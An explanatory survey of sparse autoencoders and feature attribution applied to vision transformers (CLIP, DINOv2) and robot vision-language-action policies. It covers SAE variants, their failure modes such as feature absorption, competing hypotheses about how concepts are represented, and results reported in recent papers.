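# Sparse autoencoders and feature attribution in vision models and robot policies

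## Background: image encoders, robot policies and their internal features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal state of a larger one in simpler terms. For each piece of its input, the larger network computes an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. The SAE learns a large set of directions in this vector space, called its dictionary, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Each SAE unit, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called a feature. Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input, or among the activations and features inside the network.

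Researchers apply sparse autoencoders and feature attribution to image encoders, which turn a photograph into vectors, as well as to video models and robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. For robots, the motive is partly practical. An engineer can inspect the kinematics and control model of a traditional robot, but Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that when a learned policy fails, there is no principled way to find out why beyond watching its behaviour. Features seem to offer a way to find the causes of such failures. However, a feature does not necessarily match a concept, meaning something a person can name and recognise, such as "water" or "striped belly".

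Sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), comes from the study of animal vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented pieces of an image. They trained an algorithm to describe natural images with few active elements at a time, and the elements it learned resembled those cells. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is also usual in SAEs. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, as did Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The latter group trained dictionaries of up to 131,072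 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Work on image networks followed within about a year.

### How a vision transformer represents an image

Most of the image encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer first cuts an image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned matrix turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in ViT-Base), and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vector is called a patch token. The network also puts one extra token, the CLS token (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no part of the image.

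These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer does two things. Self-attention (MSA) lets every token take in information from every other token, and a small network (MLP) then processes each token by itself. With LN for a rescaling step and z for the tokens, layer ℓ computes

z′ℓ = MSA(LN(zℓ₋₁)) + zℓ₋₁

zℓ = MLP(LN(z′ℓ)) + z′ℓ

Both lines end by adding the input back. Each token therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer contributes. Most SAEs for vision take their activations from this stream. After the last layer, the CLS token serves as the summary of the whole image.

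Because attention connects all patches from the first layer on, the token for a square of pond can carry information about the duck beside it. If a feature is strong on that token, the network holds the information there, but the information may have come from elsewhere in the picture.

What the vectors encode depends on the training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map into one shared space. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), a review, explains that a batch of N images and N texts has N² possible pairings, and training pulls the N real pairs together and pushes the other N² − N apart. The trained model can classify images without further training. A user writes "A photo of a duck",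 "A photo of a goose" and so on, and picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's.

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) learns from images without text. Its training set contains 142 million images, most of them retrieved from a pool of 1.2 billion because they resembled images in curated datasets. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two receive different crops of the same image, and one loss trains the student to match the teacher's CLS token output. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's outputs for patches hidden from the student. Oquab and colleagues avoided captions because a caption only approximates what an image contains, and a model trained on captions may not learn pixel-level detail.

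Encoding water directly helps CLIP match an image to a caption such as "duck on a lake", while it helps DINOv2 only if it makes one view of a scene easier to match with another. Such differences seem to appear in the models' internal features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that is active on the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, while the nearest DINOv2 feature was strongest on lamps. Because they searched by hand, this is better evidence that CLIP has such a feature than that DINOv2 lacks one.

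### How a robot policy produces actions

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends it to produce movement, which designers have done in several ways. RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to output robot actions as discrete tokens, just as it outputs words. OpenVLA-OFT replaced these tokens with continuous values. π0.5 adds a separate network, the action expert, which generates commands by flow matching. It starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a plausible sequence of actions. The expert in π0.5 attends to the vision-language model's tokens at every layer, while the expert in SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, alternates between attending to those tokens and to its own action tokens. Anyone who studies such a policy has to choose which part to examine, and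 the parts may represent different information.

A classifier processes each photograph once, whereas a robot's actions change what its next camera image shows. A small error early in a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) can therefore carry the arm into positions that no training example covered. This makes measurements on single activations a poor guide to behaviour. For example, Grant and colleagues trained SAEs that reconstructed over 95% of the variance in certain π0.5 activations, but when the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the robot failed nearly every attempt.

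Running thousands of rollouts on hardware is slow, so most studies use simulation. A common choice is LIBERO, a benchmark from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, with 130 manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. It has four suites:

- LIBERO-Spatial: 10 tasks that all ask for a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
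- LIBERO-Object: 10 tasks, each with a different object to pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal: 10 tasks with the same objects in the same layout and a different goal each time.
- LIBERO-100: 90 short tasks and 10 long ones that mix all of these demands.

The simulator measures success by checking only whether the end state meets logical conditions, such as the drawer being open or the bowl being on the plate. It does not record why the arm moved as it did.

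Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how robots learn one task after another, but VLA researchers mostly use it as a general test of competence. Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO often succeed in over 90% of attempts, yet Grant and colleagues cite tests in which OpenVLA's and π0's success rates fell to zero on every task when the objects were shifted slightly. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a policy is following the instruction or moving to where the object stood during training.

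### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look inside a network is to take one neuron and collect the images that activate it. This sometimes works well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an older image classifier, InceptionV1, that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and could find no subtle property that these share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

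The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

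Numbers help here. Suppose the five properties are water, car front, cat face, grass and lettering, and the two dimensions are two neurons. A regular pentagon gives

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car front | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cat face | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Grass | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Lettering | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 2 is positive for both car fronts and cat faces, so its top images would include both, which makes it hard to interpret. Each property still has its own direction, but most of these directions don't line up with any neuron. Storing properties this way causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. A photograph of a car with lettering on its door gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 on neuron 1 and zero on neuron 2, exactly what a weaker signal for water would give. If each property occurs independently in a tenth of images, this combination occurs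 in one image in a hundred, and the network may perform better with that occasional confusion than if it left out three properties. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode human-understandable concepts as directions that add together. Elhage and colleagues give arguments for it, but they also say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Some evidence comes from InceptionV1, a real network in which Olah and colleagues traced a clean car detector whose signal was spread, one layer later, over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four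 equally likely inputs, each of which calls for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the ambiguous neuron.

If one rotated all the vectors in the residual stream and applied the reverse rotation to the weights that read them, the network would compute exactly the same outputs. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and there is little reason to expect them to mean anything. Researchers use SAEs to find meaningful directions instead.

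### What a feature represents, what it causes, and what changing it does

Suppose an SAE trained on CLIP has a feature that activates strongly on the pond patches in the photograph of the duck, and CLIP labels the photograph "waterbird". This raises three questions, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

To find out what a feature's activation represents, researchers usually collect the images on which the feature is strongest and look for what they share, or compare its average strength on images with and without a particular thing, such as water. If the feature is consistently stronger on images with water, we can conclude that CLIP encodes water.

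Attribution methods try to identify what caused a model's output for a single image. If a model labels a photograph "waterbird", the water may have produced the label, or the shape of the bill alone may have. Attribution methods assign a share of the result to internal features, such as one that represents water, or to parts of the image, such as the patches showing the pond.

To see what happens when a feature's activation changes, a researcher can set it to zero (ablation) or to a chosen value (steering) and run the rest of the network.

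The answers to these questions can differ for the same feature. The feature may track water perfectly even though later layers don't use it. It may push the output towards "waterbird" but be unnecessary, because the bill pushes the same way and is enough to keep the label when the feature is removed. Forcing the feature to a high value on a photograph of a desert may well produce a water-related label, even though the feature played no part in the original output. Stevens and colleagues make a version of this point against methods that stop at correlation, arguing that a correlation between an activation and a concept does not prove that the concept drives the model's decisions.

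*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that the background can mislead a classifier about the bird. CLIP was right 22.43% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. Joseph and colleagues picked out SAE features that were stronger on one kind of background than on the other, and the images that activated these features most did show land or water scenes. The neurons they selected in the same way were highly polysemantic. These results are fairly good evidence about what CLIP represents.

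Setting the features to zero had a much smaller effect than one might expect from the pictures. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 24.61% at the best layer and did not change at layers 1, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11. A looser selection rule, which tolerated a loss of up to 4% on the other combinations, raised it to 36.6% at layer 5, so the background does affect CLIP's answers. It is less clear why the stricter rule had no effect at six layers. Other features there may carry the same information, or the rule may have selected too few features to make a difference.

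Robot policies show the same gap between the information they encode and the information they use. Grant and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the residual streams of VLAs and easily recovered the instruction. But in four of the five VLAs they tested, the instruction had less influence than the camera image whenever the scene alone made the goal clear.

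## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a visual activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds up the results. For the activation x of one token, the two steps are

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a vector of n numbers (768 in ViT-Base), and x̂ is its reconstruction.
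- f is the list of feature strengths, f₁ to fₘ, where m is the dictionary size.
- W_enc is the encoder matrix, with one row of n weights per feature. Multiplying it by the activation gives each feature a score.
- W_dec is the decoder matrix, with one column per feature. Column i is the direction dᵢ of feature i, also known as an atom.
- b_pre is a typical activation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. b_enc raises or lowers each feature's score.
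- σ is a function that sets most of the scores to zero.

Written out, the reconstruction is x̂ = b_pre + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ, with nearly all of the strengths at zero. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

over a large collection of activations, while the weights of the image network stay fixed. ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. No labels enter the process. Since m is larger than n, an autoencoder with no limit on f could simply copy the activation through, and its features would tell us nothing. The limit on f is therefore the most important design choice, and the main variants differ in how they impose it.

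### How the variants keep most features at zero

Early SAEs for vision transformers, including those of Stevens and colleagues, use a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and S(f) is the L1 norm, the sum of all the strengths. L0, the number of nonzero features, would be the ideal penalty, but gradient descent can't minimise it directly because a small change in a strength usually doesn't change the count.

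The L1 norm provides a gradient, but it makes the SAE underestimate the strengths. If an activation is one atom of length 1 multiplied by a strength a, and the SAE gives that atom strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the estimate is too low by λ/2. The SAE can also reduce the penalty without making the strengths any sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual recipe prevents this by fixing the length of each atom at 1.

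*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sparsity penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes reconstruction error alone. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes and lets the engineer set the number of active features directly. However, every token gets the same k, so a patch of empty sky receives as many features as a patch with a duck's eye and bill.

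*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the B × k largest scores across a batch of B activations. Some activations in the paper used a single feature and others more than 80. During training, the features kept for one activation therefore depend on the other activations in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold removes this dependence. It is the smallest score kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

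JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each feature. A score above θ passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero. The loss penalises L0 itself, and training uses an approximate gradient at the jump, where the true gradient doesn't exist. The engineer can't set the number of active features directly and has to search for a λ that gives the desired number. In tests on the language model Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every k they tried. But when they put the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK damaged its predictions less than JumpReLU did only at k = 16. The ranking of two SAEs can therefore depend on whether it is based on reconstruction or on the effect on the model, and it may differ again for images.

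Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian dolls, instead change the dictionary by nesting small sets of features inside larger ones. Each set has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages general features in the smallest set and more specific ones among the features added by larger sets. Nesting doesn't determine how many features are active, so these SAEs also need one of the other rules.

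### Overlapping atoms and matching pursuit

All of these encoders compute every score in one step, without regard to what the other features already explain. This can go wrong, for example, when x = (3, 2), the three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and there are no biases. If the encoder's rows are the atoms, their scores are 3, 2 and 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6.

| Method | Features kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
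|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 1 | 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) | (2.88, 2.16) | 0.04 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) + 3 × (1, 0) | (5.88, 2.16) | 8.32 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.12 × (1, 0) | (3.00, 2.16) | 0.0256 |
| Best possible pair | 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) | (3, 2) | 0 |

When TopK keeps a second feature, the result is 208 times worse because the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0) overlap and the decoder adds their shared content twice.

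Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from sparse coding, avoids this by choosing one atom at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds it into an SAE. The encoder picks the atom with the highest score, subtracts that atom's contribution from the activation and scores all the atoms again on the remainder. In the example, the remainder after one step is (0.12, −0.16). The atom (0.8, 0.6) now scores zero, because the subtraction removed everything along it, and (1, 0) scores 0.12. Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen score, here from 0.04 to 0.04 − 0.12² = 0.0256, so an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse. A user can also stop earlier or later without retraining. But matching pursuit is greedy, so once it has picked (0.8, 0.6), it can't go back and find the pair that fits exactly.

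A trained encoder can learn to compensate for overlapping atoms because its rows don't have to match them. If training halved the encoder weights of the third feature to (0.4, 0.3), its score would fall to 1.8 and TopK would keep the two atoms that reconstruct x exactly. But the encoder uses the same weights for every input. For the activation (3, 0), it would keep (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0.8, 0.6) at strength 1.2, giving (3.96, 0.72), which still counts some content twice. In small experiments on handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that matching pursuit overcame the difficulty one-step encoders have with overlapping atoms.

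### Choices peculiar to images

In a language model, the obvious input to an SAE is the activation of a single token. In a vision model, the input can be each patch token separately or one vector for the whole image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that most vision SAEs use one vector per image, which is the CLS token or, if the encoder has none, the average of the patch tokens. Chiaburu and colleagues and Stevens and colleagues use patch tokens, which show where in the image a feature is active and supply a couple of hundred training examples per image. To measure a feature's strength in the whole image, Chiaburu and colleagues take its maximum over the patches. This preserves the signal from a small object, whereas averaging would almost erase a feature that is active on one patch in 196.

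The choice of training tokens affects which features an SAE can find. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) trained an SAE on all 261 tokens that a version of DINOv2 computes for an image: 256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no patch. Only one feature was active exclusively on the CLS token, but hundreds were active only on registers. The register features responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. An SAE trained only on patch tokens could not have learned them in this form.

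Attention spreads information between patches, so a feature can be active in patches that don't contain what it responds to. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, Fel and colleagues found features that are active almost everywhere except on the object, yet are among the three most important for recognising the class. A heatmap of such a feature would suggest that the classifier relies on the background, but the feature is no longer active when the researchers mask the animal.

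Researchers agree less on which layer to use. For the language model GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues chose a layer three quarters of the way through because they expected it to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next word. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could read a patch's exact position from its activation up to layer 8. After that, the positional information shrinks to little more than a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. An SAE trained on an early layer therefore has to represent much positional information that the last layer no longer contains.

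Dictionary size is usually a multiple of n. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features, 32 times the width of ViT-Base, and Fel and colleagues used 32,000. A larger dictionary reconstructs better but tends to have more dead features, which are never active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) recommends moderate sizes for CLIP and DINOv2. In its tests, larger dictionaries matched human labels better, but the matched features tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of the image changed.

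### Variance explained and L0

Papers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of active features per activation. Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with that of a trivial method which always predicts the mean activation x̄:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over a set of test activations. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. Explained variance needs to be read alongside k, the number of features allowed to be active, because a larger k makes reconstruction easier. Fel and colleagues explained more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations with k = 8, using the identities and strengths of eight features to approximate each activation of 768 numbers.

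An SAE can get a high reconstruction score and still lose information that later layers need. Squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so losing a small component adds little to it, even if that component matters a great deal to later layers. Different measures can also give very different results for the same SAE. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, and by one common measure, its reconstructions undid 98.2% of the damage caused by deleting the activations. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

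A useless dictionary can also score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could contain a feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation with one active feature but reveal no structure in them.

### Splitting and absorption

The pressure to use few features can also produce features that don't match human concepts. In feature splitting, several features each represent part of one concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE may represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither feature matches the concept well alone, although together they contain it. Whether this counts as splitting depends partly on which concepts one expected to find, since stripes and bellies are also concepts.

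Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, and more specialised features activate there instead. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for birds and one for ducks. A photograph of a duck should activate both. But if the duck atom also contains the bird direction, the duck feature can reconstruct both parts alone, and the SAE uses one fewer active feature without losing accuracy. The bird feature then stays at zero on ducks. Someone who looked at the images that activate it most would see only birds and might well label it "bird". They would then wrongly conclude from its zero activation on a duck that the network had not represented a bird. Removing the bird feature would also leave the bird information in ducks' activations unchanged.

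In a related failure, which Klotz and colleagues call composition, the autoencoder merges concepts that occur together. If nearly every duck in the training images is on water, using a single feature for both duck and water is sparser than using two.

Hierarchical concepts such as bird and duck may require a different encoder. Costa and colleagues start from earlier evidence that networks tend to place subtypes at right angles to their general concept, while subtypes at the same level may overlap. On synthetic data with this structure, the existing SAEs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, failed to recover it faithfully. Their matching-pursuit SAE did better, which makes sense because it removes the general direction before searching for a specific one. The synthetic data was built with the same structure that motivated the method, so the result is weaker evidence of how often real image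 encoders are organised this way.

### What the linear representation hypothesis assumes

SAEs owe their justification to the linear representation hypothesis. Costa and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues state it formally, and one can divide it into four premises about the directions that add up to an activation:

- **More features than dimensions:** m is much larger than n.
- **Near-orthogonal directions:** for any two different atoms of length 1, |dᵢ · dⱼ| ≤ ε, where ε is small.
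- **Few active at once:** at most k strengths differ from zero, and k is much smaller than m.
- **Alignment with human concepts:** each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise.

When atoms are nearly orthogonal, a dot product can detect one feature with little interference from the others. In the example above, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8, which caused the double counting.

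Training an SAE can ensure at most the three structural premises. The designer sets the number of features by choosing m, and a penalty or TopK keeps few of them active. The basic loss has no term for near-orthogonality, so the dictionary's directions will be nearly orthogonal only if that happens to help reconstruction or if the designer adds something to encourage it. No term in the loss rewards features for matching human concepts. Suppose (1, 0) stood for water and (0, 1) for grass. With k = 1, an SAE would reconstruct the activation (3, 2) better with (0.8, 0.6), a fixed mixture of the two, than with either alone, and nothing in the loss would favor the concepts a person would name.

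Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the structural conditions may be necessary for the hypothesis but are not sufficient. Even when an SAE reconstructs activations with few features, researchers therefore need separate tests to determine whether those features mean anything to people.

### Concepts as regions

Other researchers also doubt the structural premises. Fel and colleagues adopted the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption for DINOv2, then checked how well their dictionary fitted it. They used an archetypal SAE, which builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations to make training more repeatable.

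Several results fit poorly with the assumption that features are sparse and nearly orthogonal. Three features were active across the entire dataset, and they encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The atoms started out random and became less orthogonal during training. The 100 most important features for a task pointed in more similar directions than 100 random ones, and the 50 most important for segmentation, the task of outlining objects, were all active along object boundaries. Some pairs of atoms, such as those for white and black shirts, were almost exact opposites.

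Some of this evidence counts less against the hypothesis than the rest. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite atoms to describe a single axis from black to white. The archetypal design may also have produced some of the clustering, because averages of real activations reflect any unevenness in how those activations are spread. The features that are always active are harder to reconcile with sparsity, but there are only three among 32,000.

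Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are regions instead of directions. In their Minkowski representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few mixtures, each of which blends a handful of points called archetypes. One mixture might place a token near "rabbit" among the animals and another near "brown" among the colours. A mixture's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so it stays within the region between its archetypes, whereas a direction has no such limit.

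Part of the argument comes from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the region those vectors enclose, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. This is correct but not enough to establish the hypothesis, because the vectors that a head averages change with every image, so they provide no permanent landmark for "rabbit". The residual stream also contains MLP outputs, to which the argument doesn't apply.

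The experiments are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues call them preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the area where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed tokens as well as the SAE did. That comparison somewhat favours the archetypes, because they are fitted to one image at a time, while the SAE uses the same dictionary for every image.

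If the hypothesis is right, the archetypes would be difficult to recover because, in general, the activations of one layer don't determine which regions produced them. For example, a square is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical edge, but it is also the sum of two squares of half its width. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers.

### Concepts as curved manifolds

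Many visual properties, such as hue, orientation and distance, vary continuously. A network may represent such a property as a manifold, a smooth and often curved shape with few dimensions, like a circle or a bent sheet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

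Suppose an image encoder represented hue as a circle of radius 1 in a plane. An SAE could reconstruct every hue exactly using four atoms along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with at most two active at once. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape. The SAE could instead tile the circle, for example with twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart and only the nearest one active. No hue would then be more than 15 degrees from an atom, and the SAE would explain about 98% of the variance on average. Each of the twelve features would look monosemantic, perhaps "orange" or "turquoise", but none would show that the hues form a circle. The curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, each tuned to one orientation, look like a tiling of this kind.

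To see which solution SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues first built synthetic activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best at around k = 4. With fewer active features, they split the shapes among unrelated groups. When more features were active, redundant ones overlapped, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model in which days of the week form a ring and colours form a curved surface. Moving an activation along such a manifold, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the manifolds affect behaviour. All the SAEs explained at least 85% of the variance, but they needed many more features for each manifold than the manifold has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which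 recur every ten years, and others for the decade.

The evidence on manifolds comes from synthetic data and language, while the evidence on regions comes from a vision model but is weaker. Image encoders probably have some curved representations, because patch tokens within one image form smooth, low-dimensional sets in DINOv2, even after Fel and colleagues remove positional information. It is unknown how much of an image encoder's dictionary consists of tiles.

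Even if either objection holds, an SAE with low reconstruction error preserves the shape of the activations, since x̂ stays close to x. A single feature can also still detect part of a concept's range, so strong activity of the "orange" feature is evidence of orange. But adjusting that feature is a poor way to change the concept. Removing it leaves in place the features that cover neighbouring parts of the range, and forcing it to a high value may push the activation off the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as one reason why steering single features often works badly.

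The whole concept would then correspond to a group of features, which is hard to find. Grouping features by similar direction works poorly, because features on opposite sides of a ring point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success using statistics on which features are active together and which exclude each other. On the SAE from Llama, this method found groups for temperature and colour without labels, and an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider it an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. But when they used labels to pick just three features for days and three for colours, and projected the activations onto the space those features span, the continuous shapes reappeared.

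## Features found in image models and what editing them does

Stevens and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 24,576 features, one for CLIP and one for DINOv2, on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12, using the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. They explored the dictionaries by looking at the images on which a feature is strongest (its top images). Besides the Brazil feature, they found a CLIP feature for accidents, which is active on photographs of crashed cars and planes, cartoons of crashes, and damaged metal in general. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to the same pictures. Another CLIP feature responds to a portrait of George Washington and other symbols of the United States, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV.

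Stevens and colleagues attribute such features to CLIP's captions. This is plausible, since a photograph and a cartoon of a crash look different but their captions may well share a word. However, the two models were also trained on different images. Stevens and colleagues chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features, so their dictionaries may look tidier than most.

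In Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32, which have 49,152 features per layer, a patch token typically activated 300 to 700 features, and patches near the centre of the image activated the most. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50 active features per token. Joseph and colleagues take this as a sign that vision and language models process information differently, but the number of active features depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. In their own tests on one part of layer 0, it ranged from 57 to 598 as they weakened the penalty.

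### Features for whole categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) counted interesting features to find out how common they are, which browsing can't show. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* uses WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in which a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi and a corgi is a kind of dog. For each feature, they listed the classes on which it is active and found the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes on which it is active.

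For example, if a category contains five classes and a feature is active on exactly those five, its coverage is 1. If the feature is also active on one class from a distant branch, the narrowest category containing all six might have 200 classes, and coverage falls to 6/200, or 0.03. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalizes a feature heavily for a single stray class.

One study trained SAEs on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, with 12,288 features per layer. It compared these features with random directions and with the model's original units.

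| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The gap between 479 and 6 is too large to be chance, so the SAEs did find structure that random directions miss. But the 479 are only about one feature in a thousand. Some of them may not represent any broader category, because a feature that is active on a single class also has a coverage of 1. The clearest evidence comes from layer 36, where 90 features each cover several classes and exactly match a category, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays together.

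Olson and colleagues tested how useful these features are without editing them. They trained a linear classifier on the SAE's output in place of the original embedding and applied it to images unlike those in training. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.19% to 61.83% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, and from 62.18% to 63.38% on sketches. It fell from 75.15% to 66.31% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. For CLIP, the SAE raised accuracy slightly on sketches but lowered it on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. For ResNet, an older kind of network, it lowered accuracy on every set.

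These results don't support the paper's general claim that SAE features improve performance on unfamiliar images. The loss on ImageNet-R may have occurred because a dictionary trained on photographs lacks atoms for the properties of paintings. Giving the classifier more inputs probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embedding. However, Olson and colleagues say more careful tuning might have improved the original embeddings' scores.

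### Local and global features

A feature labeled "dog" may depend on the whole animal or only on a patch of fur. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) calls this difference information scope. A local feature depends on the contents of its patch, while a global feature depends on the whole image. The paper measures information scope for dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 features, trained on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP models.

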